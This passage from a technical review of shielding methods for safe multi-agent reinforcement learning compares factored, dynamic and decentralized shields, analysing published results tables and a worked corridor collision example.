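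Without shields, raising the penalty for collisions did not guarantee that agents using independent Q-learning would avoid collisions during evaluation, and they took more steps to reach their targets. On the MIT and SUNY maps, some agents learned to give up on their targets, since staying away from the other agent avoided the penalty. CQ-learning did better, and a fairly small penalty removed most of its collisions, but some remained.

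### Results with two agents

The main comparison used CQ-learning with no shield, with a centralized shield, and with factored shields that each covered a 3-by-3 block. Each entry gives the average reward, followed by the average number of steps.

| Map (fewest possible steps) | Independent Q-learning | CQ-learning | CQ, centralized shield | CQ, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR (5) | −10.20 / 30.35 | 89.53 / 8.66 | 93.85 / 7.03 | 93.74 / 7.31 |
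| Pentagon (10) | −19.17 / 46.58 | 88.96 / 10.96 | 88.44 / 12.08 | 84.88 / 13.20 |
| MIT (18) | 77.33 / 20.84 | 30.38 / 42.93 | 73.94 / 28.38 | 37.96 / 29.96 |
| SUNY (10) | −160.18 / 34.80 | 84.78 / 13.97 | 88.44 / 11.97 | 83.77 / 14.02 |

No collisions occurred with either kind of shield. Without a shield, CQ-learning averaged between 0.20 and 0.90 collisions, depending on the map, and independent Q-learning averaged up to 72.60. These are probably totals for the ten evaluation episodes of a run, since 72.60 collisions would be too many for one episode of about 35 steps.

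Agents with the centralized shield also earned more reward and reached their goals sooner than unshielded CQ-learners on three of the four maps, though they did slightly worse on Pentagon. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable. On the MIT map, independent Q-learning had the best result and no collisions, but it had no guarantee of staying collision-free and did very badly on the other three maps.

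ElSayed-Aly and colleagues conclude that factored shields led to policies similar in quality to those learned with the centralized shield. Their table supports this for ISR, where the rewards differ by 0.11 points, and roughly supports it for Pentagon and SUNY, where the rewards were 3.56 and 4.67 points lower with factored shields. The table doesn't support the conclusion for MIT, where the reward was 73.94 with the centralized shield and 37.96 with factored ones. Agents also took more steps with factored shields on every map, and on Pentagon and SUNY they earned less than agents using CQ-learning without a shield.

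Delays at borders cannot explain the MIT result, because the agents needed only about 1.6 more steps with factored shields. Wall hits could explain it. Each one loses an agent 9 more points than a valid move does, so about four extra hits per agent would be enough. The reported rewards may instead include the shields' penalties, but the paper does not say which explanation is correct. A few bad runs may also have pulled down the average, since the table does not show how much the ten runs differed.

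Elsewhere in the paper, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues acknowledge that factored shields sometimes produce worse policies, for example because agents lose time switching shields. ElSayed-Aly's 2024 dissertation, *Safe Sequential Decision Making in Uncertain Environments*, describes the factored approach as more scalable and the centralized shield as "closer to optimal". This description fits the table better than the claim of similar quality.

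The shields stayed on during evaluation, so these scores also measure the agents and their shields together. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* found that adding a better procedure for resolving collisions could change which learning method looked best, and warns against crediting such gains to the learned policy. Similarly, the 2021 results don't show how well the trained agents would have avoided each other with the shields off.

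### Results with four agents

CQ-learning could not handle more than two agents on these maps, so the test with four agents used MADDPG, in which neural-network agents train with information about one another but act on their own afterwards. The test also used a different environment, adapted from the cooperative navigation tasks in *CM3* (2018). Four particles had to reach their targets quickly in two layouts, called "cross" and "antipodal". A particle received a higher reward the closer it was to its target and lost 1 point for each collision.

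Positions in the original environment are continuous, which a shield with a finite list of states cannot handle. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore restricted the particles to positions 0.1 apart and gave each shield a 5-by-5 block of these positions.

Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times in the cross layout and 14,419 times in the antipodal one, averaged over ten runs. Agents with factored shields never collided in either layout. In the cross layout, rewards were about the same with and without shields. In the antipodal layout, the unshielded agents earned more. They collided about 0.7 times per episode, which reduced their reward by only about 0.7 points, probably less than they would have lost by going around each other.

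*Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023), a survey, correctly summarizes the advance as scaling from two agents to four, but the two-agent and four-agent tests used different environments and learning methods. The four-agent test also had no centralized shield for comparison, so it shows that factored shields can protect four agents but not how much they reduce performance.

Xiao and colleagues later filled part of this gap by running factored shields with CQ-learning and four agents on each grid map. The agents still had no collisions during training, but they needed more steps and earned less reward than agents under the shields that Xiao and colleagues propose, which merge when agents come close. The researchers could not use factored shields in their second environment because it was unbounded, so they would have had to compute shields in advance for infinitely many regions.

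### Where to draw the borders

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew their regions by hand, using what they knew about each problem, and left automating this to future work. Larger regions mean fewer crossings between shields. In an open 3-by-3 block, eight of the nine cells lie on the edge, so an agent is nearly always one move away from another shield, while in a 5-by-5 block 16 of the 25 cells lie on the edge. But larger regions also have larger games and can contain more agents at once.

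Natural boundaries can help divide the space. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses factored shields for a single agent that cannot fully observe its surroundings. In its main example, the designers split the model into four rooms and compute a winning region for each room separately. This split also relies on knowledge of the particular problem. A doorway is a convenient border for a single agent because there are so few cells to cross. But it is also where agents in a team are most likely to queue, so it may be the worst place for a rule that makes the next agent wait.

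Good borders don't help much when agents crowd together. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) argue in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that factored shields bring no significant gain in scalability unless very few agents ever interact. If ten agents may need to pass through the same region at once, its shield needs at least ten places. For a single 3-by-3 block with five ordinary moves, that means 10¹⁰ labels and 7¹⁰ joint actions, or almost 3 × 10¹⁸ combinations. The designer can give the region three places instead, but then the other agents have to wait outside.

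## Shields that merge when agents come close

Factored shields make agents wait at fixed borders. In the dynamic shielding of Xiao and colleagues, each agent instead starts with its own shield, which covers only the states that the agent can reach in the next $k$ time steps. Shields merge when their agents come close to each other and split again when the agents move apart.

Dynamic shields also work in unbounded environments, but they require solving new safety games while the agents are acting. Each game covers only the next $k$ steps, which weakens the guarantee.

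### Merging and splitting

The algorithm has three phases in each time step:

1. **Clustering.** The algorithm sorts the agents into groups by their current states. In navigation tasks, agents that are near each other go into the same group.
2. **Reconstruction.** A group keeps its shield if it has the same members as before and the shield has not expired. Otherwise the algorithm computes a new shield from the states of all the group's members. It also does this when an agent tries to leave the states that its shield covers.
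3. **Shielding.** Each shield corrects its group's joint action if it is unsafe, with the usual penalty for the agents it corrects.

A merge is therefore a new computation for a larger group. The orange, green and red agents that queued at the border between two factored shields would share one shield. It would receive all three moves together and could approve (left, left, left), so no agent would have to wait.

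Splitting keeps the games small. On an open grid, an agent with five moves can reach at most 25 cells in three steps. For four agents, the number of combinations of positions and actions depends mostly on how they are grouped:

| Grouping | Positions × actions |
|---|---|
| Four agents on their own | 4 × 125 = 500 |
| Two pairs | 2 × 15,625 = 31,250 |
| One group of four | about 244 million |

Xiao and colleagues do not say how close agents must be before their shields merge, but the lookahead implies a minimum distance. Two grid agents moving towards each other close the gap by two cells per step, so with a lookahead of $k$ steps they can collide within it if they start up to $2k$ cells apart. Separate shields can rule out a collision over those $k$ steps only if the agents start farther apart than that. With $k = 3$, shields would have to merge once agents are within six cells of each other,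 and a longer lookahead would produce larger groups.

### A safety game with a time limit

The game for a group is the usual safety game with a step counter added. If $G$ is the set of ordinary game states, the new set is

$$G^k = G \times \{1, \dots, k\}.$$

Play starts at $(g_0, 1)$, where $g_0$ describes the group's current state, and each move increases the counter by 1. The team wins if it stays safe until the counter reaches its limit, so the solver needs to consider only the states the group can reach by then.

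The solver also needs a model of how actions change the state. If the designer doesn't have one, the algorithm first trains a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and the agents' actions. The network only has to predict the parts of the state that matter for safety. For a self-driving car, it might predict the car's position but not the whole camera image. The agents collect the training data by taking random actions without a shield, so they can collide during this phase.

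Small prediction errors can add up over several steps. For a single agent, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) proved in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of a violation over $n$ steps can be estimated to within $\varepsilon$ if the model's error in each step is at most $\varepsilon/n$. For an accuracy of one percentage point over ten steps, this condition limits the error per step to 0.1 points. Xiao and colleagues leave accumulating errors out of their analysis and acknowledge that these could undermine the safety guarantee.

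### Safe for two steps, doomed at the third

Even with a perfect model, a limited lookahead can miss a collision that has already become unavoidable. Suppose blue and orange are in a long corridor and have momentum. At each step, an agent can raise or lower its speed by 1 or keep it, and then moves that many cells. Blue is in cell 1, moving right at the top speed of 3, and orange is in cell 13, moving left at the same speed. The table compares two plans:

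| Step | Both brake immediately | Both keep their speed once, then brake |
|---|---|---|
| Start | cells 1 and 13 | cells 1 and 13 |
| 1 | cells 3 and 11 | cells 4 and 10 |
| 2 | cells 4 and 10 | cells 6 and 8 |
| 3 | cells 4 and 10 | both in cell 7 |

A shield with $k = 2$ lets the agents keep their speed, because they can still stay apart for two steps. But after that first move, even the hardest braking brings them into the same cell at step 3. Recomputing the shield after every step does not help, because the new shield would detect the collision only after step 1, when no safe joint action is left. A shield with $k = 3$ would have blocked the first move.

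Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the same problem with a robot that looks two steps ahead. It avoids one vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another.

Brorholt and colleagues object that, because dynamic shields use a $k$-step lookahead, "safety is not guaranteed invariantly", meaning for all time. Xiao and colleagues had claimed the opposite in their earlier paper, in a proposition that every state and joint action is safe. They argue that a shield always covers the next $k$ steps, since otherwise the algorithm recomputes it, and that the agents stay in its winning region while it is in use. But their proof does not show that the next shield will have a safe action available, and in the corridor example it has none.

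The proposition holds if the agents can always reach a safe stop within the lookahead. On a grid without momentum, they can stay where they are, so even $k = 1$ is enough to prevent collisions. With momentum, $k$ has to be large enough to cover the braking distance.

Some designers deliberately choose a limited horizon. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses shields that limit the probability of a violation. Because this probability is often 1 over an infinite horizon, the shields cover only the next several steps. To gain computing time, the method prepares the shield for the next decision while the agent is still carrying out its current task.

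### Results with up to twelve agents

Xiao and colleagues first tested dynamic shields with a known model of the environment. On grid maps, neither the agents with dynamic shields nor those with factored shields collided during training. The agents with dynamic shields eventually needed about as many steps as unshielded agents, so the delays at borders had mostly disappeared.

The next test used two tasks with particles that have momentum and a "brake" action. In "spread", the particles cooperate to reach their targets. In "adversary", three quarters of the particles try to reach a target while misleading the rest, which also try to reach it.

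All the agents in the table below learned with MADDPG. The table compares dynamic shields with a collision penalty and with control barrier functions, which restrict actions so that a numerical measure of safety never falls below zero. The entries are average rewards over ten test runs, except in the last column, which gives average collisions. Agents using dynamic shields or barrier functions had no collisions.

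| Task and number of agents | Dynamic shields | Barrier functions | Penalty | Collisions with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, 4 | −77 | −75 | −84 | 1.3 |
| Spread, 8 | −112 | −118 | −119 | 10.0 |
| Spread, 12 | −129 | −138 | −141 | 38.2 |
| Adversary, 4 | −25 | −23 | −30 | 1.1 |
| Adversary, 8 | −1 | −2 | −5 | 6.8 |
| Adversary, 12 | 21 | 18 | 16 | 43.5 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that dynamic shields interfere less than barrier functions as teams grow. The averages favor the shields, but the evidence is weak. With 12 agents, the shields lead by 9 points in "spread" and 3 in "adversary", while the reported variation for each method is 8 to 11 points.

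In the last test, the shields used a world model learned from 300,000 rollouts. The safety rate, apparently the share of time steps without a collision, stayed above 90% with four and eight agents. It fell by no more than 5% as the team grew, compared with 10% to 20% for the agents without shields. Even so, a rate of just over 90% would mean a collision in almost one step out of ten. Xiao and colleagues also removed the "brake" action in this test, so the collisions could have come from errors in the learned model or from agents that could no longer stop in time.

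Xiao and colleagues describe their method as working in real time, but they do not report the value of $k$ or the computation time per step. They say they have not analysed the running time, which depends heavily on the game solver. It is therefore unclear how large a group the method can handle before the next action is due.

### Plans that end in a safe stop

A shield with limited lookahead can keep a team safe indefinitely if every plan it accepts ends in a state from which the team can stay safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods based on this idea. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as braking to a halt, and the agent may follow its learned policy only while the backup would still keep it safe. These methods can be too cautious because they check the backup and not what the learned policy would do next. An agent about to swerve around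 an obstacle may have to brake because braking one step later would be too late.

*MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) extended one of these methods, model predictive shielding, to teams. Before each step, the algorithm simulates what would happen if all agents took their learned actions once and then braked. If some agents could not stop safely, it switches them to braking immediately and simulates again, because a braking agent may be in someone else's way. It repeats this until everyone can stop safely, and if the search gets stuck, all agents brake. Blue and orange would brake at the start of the corridor example, while agents elsewhere could continue as planned. The team stays safe forever if it starts in a state from which it can stop safely and the simulation predicts every movement exactly, because each step then leads to another such state. In tests with three or four agents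 and as many obstacles, the shielded agents never collided, while unshielded agents in the hardest setting stayed safe less than half the time. The shielded agents also reached their goals far more often than under a simpler shield that made the whole team brake whenever one agent had to, often by a factor of about ten. With four agents, however, they reached their goals much less often than unshielded ones. The algorithm needs a central computer that knows the state of the whole team.

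### Exchanging planned paths

The online method of Raju and colleagues also works with groups of nearby agents, but each agent computes its own corrections. Agents can communicate if they are within a set distance of each other or connected by a chain of other agents. Each agent in such a group shares its next $k$ planned moves with the rest.

Suppose blue, green and red all plan to enter the same cell in two steps, and blue has the lowest priority. Blue searches for a new path first, then green, and red continues as planned. Each search treats a cell as blocked whenever a higher-priority agent will be there. If an agent finds no path, it looks for a route to the nearest free cell, and the agents along that route each move one step to make room. Any agent except the one with the highest priority may have to give way.

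Priorities change so that no agent has to give way forever. An agent that reaches its goal gets lower priority than those still travelling. In one simulation, nine agents filled a 3-by-3 square, and the others made way to let the middle agent out.

The safety proof assumes that movements are deterministic and that an agent can always wait in its cell, so the momentum problem cannot arise. The rules also apply only to the agents' positions at a single time, so they can forbid two agents from sharing a cell but not from swapping cells.

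The computation time did not depend on map size. Three agents needed at most 0.28 seconds to resolve a conflict with a lookahead of five steps, whether the grid was 3 by 3 or 50 by 50. Sixty agents with a lookahead of ten steps needed between 1.7 and 102 seconds. In every setting, the longest time equals the shortest multiplied by the number of agents, so Raju and colleagues probably calculated the worst case instead of measuring it. Brorholt and colleagues object that the method may be slow and that it assumes immediate communication. The times support the first objection, at least for large groups of agents that must act every second.

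### Who has to communicate, and how fast

With dynamic shields, an agent on its own only needs to know that no other agent is close. Agents in a group communicate with their merged shield in every time step, as a whole team does with a centralized shield. If the group has just changed, the computer also has to solve a new game before it can reply. The published algorithm takes the states and actions of the whole team as input, so it would need to be changed before each group could run it separately.

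Planned paths contain more data than single actions, but agents can share them earlier. Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *R3R*, use this to guarantee safety for all time with only local communication. Their agents plan paths and do not learn. Each path must stay within a radius $R$ of the point where the agent planned it, and must end in an area where the agent can remain safely forever. Two agents that must keep a distance $\delta$ cannot conflict if their planning points are at least $2R + \delta$ apart. Since one of them may have moved up to $R$ since it last planned, they need a communication range of

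$$R_{\text{comm}} = 3R + \delta.$$

If $R$ is 10 metres and $\delta$ is 1 metre, the radios must reach 31 metres. An agent that can't find a new safe path keeps following its old one, so a failed search delays the agent but doesn't endanger it. Vielmetti and colleagues simulated up to 128 vehicles, though they assumed that agents within range can exchange unlimited data instantly.

### When many agents gather

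Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that if all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single centralized shield. For ten grid agents with a three-step lookahead, this means up to $125^{10}$, or about $9 \times 10^{20}$, combinations of positions and actions. An ordinary centralized shield would be even larger, but engineers could spend days computing it before the agents start, while a dynamic shield has to be ready in time for the next action.

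Checking agents only in pairs keeps the games small, but it can miss conflicts among three or more agents, as Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*. A drone between two others might be able to avoid the one on its left by moving right, and the one on its right by moving left, but not both at once. Each pair passes the check even though the three drones can no longer avoid a collision. Choi and colleagues therefore train agents to avoid situations in which more than two come into conflict, and use a safety filter for the most urgent pair. This greatly reduced such conflicts in their simulations and drone experiments. But the method relies on a learned policy to keep the agents from crowding together, so it can't guarantee that they never will.

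## Splitting a joint shield so that agents need not communicate

Agents under a merged shield still have to exchange messages in every time step, just when they are close together and have little time to spare. In 2022, Melcer and colleagues showed how to do all the coordination in advance. Their algorithm splits a finished centralized shield into local shields, one for each agent. Each agent looks at the current label, gets a list of permitted actions from its local shield and picks one without knowing what the others will pick. If every combination of permitted actions is safe, the local shields together form a decentralized shield.

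The trivial way to split a joint shield is for the designer to choose one safe joint action in advance for every shield state and label, and forbid all others. This always works because a centralized shield always allows at least one safe joint action, but it leaves the agents nothing to learn. The difficulty is to give each agent as much choice as possible without requiring communication.

### Why a centralized shield needs messages

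An agent's safe choices can depend on what the others choose. Melcer and colleagues give the example of a rule that an even number of agents must take a certain action. If two agents each have a button, they must either both press it or both leave it alone, so neither choice is safe or unsafe by itself.

Agents can choose independently only if the set of permitted joint actions is Cartesian. A set $C$ of joint actions is Cartesian if there are sets of individual actions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ such that

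$$C = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n.$$

In other words, $C$ contains every combination of the agents' individually permitted actions. The button rule does not meet this condition, because if each agent may press or refrain, the product also contains the two cases in which only one of them presses.

The other reason is that a centralized shield uses the joint action to update its state, and an agent without communication may not know what the others did. Melcer and colleagues adapt an example from Alshiekh and colleagues in which several agents each control a water valve. The agents can see the water flowing through every valve but not the other valves' settings, and sometimes no water flows through an open valve. If the shield has to count how long each valve has been open, an agent that sees no flow through another agent's valve can't tell whether to start counting. Two agents could then end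 up in different shield states, and the lists of allowed actions for different states may not be safe together.

A shield avoids this problem if it is unambiguous. Let $L(g)$ be the set of labels that can appear in shield state $g$. For any two joint actions $a$ and $b$ that the shield permits in state $g$ with label $l$, one of these conditions must hold:

$$\delta(g, l, a) = \delta(g, l, b) \quad \text{or} \quad L(\delta(g, l, a)) \cap L(\delta(g, l, b)) = \emptyset.$$

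Either both actions lead to the same shield state, or they lead to states that have no label in common. The next label then always identifies the next state. (The formal definition in the 2022 paper requires this only for joint actions in which at least one agent does the same thing, but the algorithm checks every pair.)

A shield is unambiguous if each label belongs to only one state, as in the corridor, where the distance determines the state. A shield can also be unambiguous when several states share a label. If the agents have momentum, for example, the same relative position can occur with many velocities, but the previous and new labels together determine the velocity.

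### Adding one action at a time

The algorithm builds the lists separately for every shield state $g$ and every label $l$ that can appear there:

1. It finds the set $C(g, l)$ of joint actions that the centralized shield permits.
2. It picks one of them, $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Each agent's list $D_i$ starts with just the action $a_i$.
3. It goes through the agents in some order and tries to add each of their other actions. Adding action $a'$ for agent $i$ would allow the new combinations

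$$\{a'\} \times \prod_{j \neq i} D_j.$$

4. It keeps $a'$ only if all of these combinations are in $C(g, l)$ and the next label would still identify the next shield state.

The algorithm also fills in a table $R$. For each shield state and label, $R$ lists the labels that could come next and the shield state each one indicates.

Melcer and colleagues illustrate the second test with a small made-up shield. The actions accepted so far can lead to state 2, which always shows label L1, or to state 3, which shows L2 or L3. Another action would add state 4, which shows L1 or L3. The action is safe, but the algorithm rejects it because an agent that saw L1 next would not know whether the shield was in state 2 or state 4.

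One pass through the agents is enough because the lists only grow, so an action that fails a test would fail it again later. When the algorithm finishes, no other action can pass the test and be added to any agent's list. The lists may still not allow as many joint actions as possible, because a different starting action or order of agents can produce lists that allow more.

### From lists to local shields

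The next step turns the lists into one automaton per agent. Each local shield stores the last shield state $g$ and label $l$. When a new label $l'$ arrives, the local shield looks up the new shield state $g'$ in $R(g, l)$ and gives its agent the list $D_i(g', l')$. At first, the automaton alternates between states where it waits for a label and states where the agent is about to act. A final step merges these states so that the automaton has the same form as any other shield.

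All the local shields use the same table $R$, start in the same shield state and read the same labels, so they are always in the same state. They differ only in the lists they give out. Even an agent's own action does not affect the update, as long as the action was on the list.

The local shields can be pre-posed or post-posed. A post-posed local shield replaces an unlisted action with a listed one and penalizes only its own agent, whereas a centralized shield must choose which agents to correct for each unsafe joint action. Unlike the centralized shield, the local shields do not interfere as little as possible. If two agents propose a safe joint action that is missing from the product of their lists, at least one of them is corrected unnecessarily.

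### The corridor without messages

In the corridor example, when the agents are away from the ends and have one empty cell between them, the centralized shield blocks only (right, left). Suppose the algorithm starts from (stay, stay) and treats blue first.

Blue's "left" and "right" are both safe while orange stays, so blue gets all three moves. Now the algorithm tries orange's "left". Together with blue's list, this would allow (left, left), (stay, left) and (right, left). The last one is a collision, so orange does not get "left". Orange's "right" is safe with all of blue's moves. The result looks like this:

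| One empty cell between | orange: left | orange: stay | orange: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **blue: left** | safe but lost | kept | kept |
| **blue: stay** | safe but lost | kept | kept |
| **blue: right** | collision | kept | kept |

Six of the eight safe joint actions remain. Blue may enter the empty cell and orange may not, so Melcer and colleagues say that blue has "right of way". If the algorithm had processed orange first, orange would have right of way, and blue could not move right.

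When the agents are next to each other, six joint actions are safe. Starting from (stay, stay) again, the algorithm adds "left" for blue but not "right", because blue would run into orange if orange stayed. It adds "right" for orange but not "left".

| Agents in neighbouring cells | orange: left | orange: stay | orange: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **blue: left** | safe but lost | kept | kept |
| **blue: stay** | collision | kept | kept |
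| **blue: right** | swap | collision | safe but lost |

Each agent can now stay where it is or move away from the other, so four joint actions remain. The agents can no longer move together in the same direction. Only one joint action would remain if each agent made only moves that are safe whatever the other does. Blue can stand still next to orange because orange's shield keeps orange from moving left.

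An agent with right of way can't leave another agent without a safe action, so blue may not push into orange's cell and force orange to move away. Otherwise, the agent with lower priority has to make room for anything the other might do. The shield guarantees safety but not progress, so this can delay the agent for a long time. For example, if blue stops two cells from orange, orange can't enter the cell between them until blue moves, even though entering it would be safe.

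The algorithm can shuffle the order of the agents for each shield state and label, so that the same agent doesn't always give way. It must shuffle them before the agents start, because they must all use lists from the same run of the algorithm.

### Choosing what to lose

No algorithm could keep all the safe moves of two neighbours. If the lists allow both (left, left) and (stay, stay), they also allow (stay, left), which is a collision. There are three ways to choose the lists so that nothing more fits in:

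| Blue may choose | Orange may choose | Joint actions | Can they move off together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, stay | stay, right | 4 | no |
| left | left, stay, right | 3 | to the left |
| left, stay, right | right | 3 | to the right |

To let the pair move left together, blue has to give up the option of standing still. It must then move left whenever orange is next to it, even if its policy would select another action.

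The 2022 algorithm finds one of these options, depending on where it starts. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives a procedure that finds all of them by working in the opposite direction, starting with lists that allow every action. For each unsafe joint action, the procedure makes one copy of the lists per agent and removes that agent's part of the joint action from the copy. It then discards any copy that allows nothing beyond what another copy allows. With one empty cell between the agents, the only unsafe joint action is (right, left), so the two options are to forbid "right" for blue or "left" for orange.

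In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) always take the option with the most joint actions. For neighbours in the corridor, this would be the option with four joint actions. When there is one empty cell between the agents, both options have six, so the number of joint actions doesn't determine which agent should have the right of way.

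The number also doesn't indicate which actions earn the most reward. In an example from Adalat and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1, only (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1, 0). If the 2022 algorithm starts from (0, 0) and handles the first agent before the second, it keeps (1, 0). In the opposite order, it keeps (0, 1) and loses the best joint action. The order is arbitrary and does not depend on the reward. Adalat and colleagues' method, based on promises between agents, is designed to recover such actions.

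Starting from (stay, stay) has a practical advantage in the corridor. The starting action never leaves an agent's list, so "stay" is then always permitted wherever standing still is safe for the team. If an agent without momentum stalls, the other local shields still allow for it.

This split also happens to protect the agents at the walls, where the centralized shield based only on distance wrongly lets one agent follow another that is stuck. The lists with four joint actions never let neighbours move in the same direction, so this collision can't happen. But if the algorithm starts from (left, left), blue has to choose "left" at the wall while orange may move into its cell. So splitting a shield with a faulty model can hide the fault or preserve it, depending on the arbitrary choice of the first joint action.

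### The safety theorem and its conditions

Melcer and colleagues proved that if the centralized shield enforces the safety specification and every joint action is available in every environment state, the algorithm's local shields form a decentralized shield that enforces the same specification.

The proof compares a team under local shields with a team under the centralized shield, one step at a time. Both start in the same shield state. The lists combine only into joint actions that the centralized shield permits, because the algorithm started from one of these and checked every combination it added. After the agents move, the next label identifies exactly one shield state, the same one the centralized shield would be in. So a team under local shields never does anything that the centralized shield would block. It also never gets stuck, since each list still contains its starting action.

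The theorem fails without the condition that every joint action is available. An environment could switch at random between two states with the same label, where the only possible joint action is $(a_0, a_1)$ in one state and $(a_1, a_0)$ in the other. Both joint actions are safe. If the lists allow both, the agents can also choose $(a_0, a_0)$, which is impossible in either state. If the lists allow only one, the agents have no possible action half of the time. So no decentralized shield can work in this environment. Many standard tasks avoid this problem. On the grid maps, for example, an agent can always choose to walk into a wall, although it loses points for doing so.

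The agents also need a shared label, which each can work out from its own observations, though these may otherwise differ. The label removes the need for messages but relies on the agents' sensors, which may have to detect a lot if the label gives the relative positions of a large team. Melcer and colleagues acknowledge that such a label is difficult or impossible to find in some environments.

Finally, every agent has to obey its local shield, a condition that Tripakis and Amato (2024) state explicitly in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*. An agent that ignores a centralized shield can also cause a collision, but a centralized shield that receives the proposed move can at least direct the other agents out of the way in the same step. Local shields can react only once the next label arrives.

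How much freedom the agents keep depends on the centralized shield. If it is Cartesian and unambiguous in every state, the local shields allow exactly the same behaviour as the centralized one. The result is then maximally permissive, meaning that no other decentralized shield allows everything it allows and more. Otherwise, the 2022 paper guarantees only that the result is at least as permissive as the trivial solution. A shield against collisions is usually Cartesian where the agents are far apart, but not where they compete for the same space.

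### The joint shield still comes first

The algorithm takes a finished centralized shield as input. Melcer and colleagues chose this route because searching for local shields directly is hard, and may be undecidable in some cases. If no centralized shield exists, no decentralized one does either, because local shields that keep the team safe would together form a centralized shield.

For a shield with $|G|$ states and $|L|$ labels, the running time of the decomposition is at most proportional to

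$$|G| \cdot |L|^2 \cdot |A| \cdot \sum_i |A^i|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of joint actions. Melcer and colleagues describe this as linear in the number of state-label pairs, $|G| \cdot |L|$. The extra factor $|L|$ comes from checking which labels could appear next, and in practice there are usually few of them.

In the experiments, producing each shield took roughly five minutes, almost all of it spent on the centralized shield. The decomposition for the grid maps took less than 30 seconds.

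For larger teams, though, the decomposition takes a lot of computation too, because $|A|$ grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents and five moves each, the product of the last two factors alone is almost 500 million for every state-label pair. A decentralized shield takes little computation to run, since each agent only looks up its own list, but decentralizing doesn't make the shield any easier to build.

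### How many joint actions remain

Splitting the shield lowers the average number of permitted joint actions from 23.30 to 22.07 on the grid maps and from 21.67 to 20.81 in the environment with momentum. This keeps about 95% and 96% of the safe joint actions, respectively, while the trivial solution would leave one per state.

As before, these averages also count the states in which the agents are far apart, so they can understate the loss for agents that are close together. In the corridor, the average over all distances falls from 8.2 to 7.4 joint actions, a loss of about 10%, but neighbours lose a third of their safe joint actions, including the only ones that let them travel together. Training the agents is a better test of whether the lost actions matter.

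### Results on the grid maps

Melcer and colleagues used the same four maps as the 2021 experiments. Two agents had to swap positions, or reach their targets from random starting positions. The rewards were largely the same, except that the agents received their 100 points only once both had arrived. A shielded agent received a penalty of 10 for each correction.

The agents used independent Q-learning for 2.5 million time steps, with ten runs per setting. The table gives the average return with its standard error, and the average number of collisions in 100 test episodes without a shield; shielded agents had no collisions.

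| Start | Map | Centralized shield | Decentralized shield | No shield | Collisions without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ISR | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 90.0 ± 0.6 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | MIT | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed | Pentagon | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 89.7 ± 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Fixed | SUNY | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.4 | 0 |
| Random | ISR | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 83.6 ± 1.4 | 2.0 |
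| Random | MIT | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Random | Pentagon | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Random | SUNY | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 | 0.4 |

The unshielded agents also learned to avoid most collisions by the end, so the shields helped mainly during training. Tripakis and Amato report that agents with decentralized shields had no collisions in training either, while unshielded agents had thousands.

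Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield is consistently better. That is fair for the table as a whole, but with random starts the decentralized shield did clearly worse on two maps, by 8.1 points on Pentagon and 5.0 on SUNY. Both gaps are more than twice their standard error.

The obvious explanation would be that the local shields block moves that the agents need. But the researchers also tested each group of agents with the other kind of shield, and the results point elsewhere:

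| Shield in training | Shield in testing | Pentagon, random starts | SUNY, random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | Centralized | 88.4 | 78.1 |
| Centralized | Decentralized | 87.8 | 77.5 |
| Decentralized | Centralized | 83.5 | 73.5 |
| Decentralized | Decentralized | 80.3 | 73.1 |

Agents trained with the centralized shield lost only 0.6 points on each map when they switched to the decentralized one. So the decentralized shield allows good policies, but agents trained with it found them less reliably.

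In 2024, Melcer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 runs per setting. They turned off random exploration during testing and discounted later rewards, so the scores are lower and only the differences between methods can be compared with the earlier results. The gap remained on Pentagon with random starts, where the 2022 method scored 32.4 ± 1.9 and the centralized shield scored 39.6 ± 2.8. Two newer ways of splitting the shield scored 37.2 and 34.1. On SUNY, the gap disappeared, as the 2022 method scored 11.9 ± 2.5 and the centralized shield scored 10.6 ± 2.4.

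Another comparison probably overstates how far the 2022 method falls behind the centralized shield. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) lists 76.1 points for the 2022 method on the ISR map with random starts, against 86.9 for the centralized shield. The table seems to mix old and new runs, because the 76.1 and the score without a shield are identical to the 2022 results, while the centralized shield's score is 8.3 points higher than in 2022.

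### Results with momentum

In the second environment, two agents move on an open grid, and each agent's actions change its velocity. One agent starts 9 cells above and 9 cells to the left of the other, or at a random relative position, and has to reach a position 9 cells below and 9 cells to the right of it. The agents must not collide, cross, or get more than 10 cells apart in either dimension. They therefore have to pass close to each other without building up too much speed.

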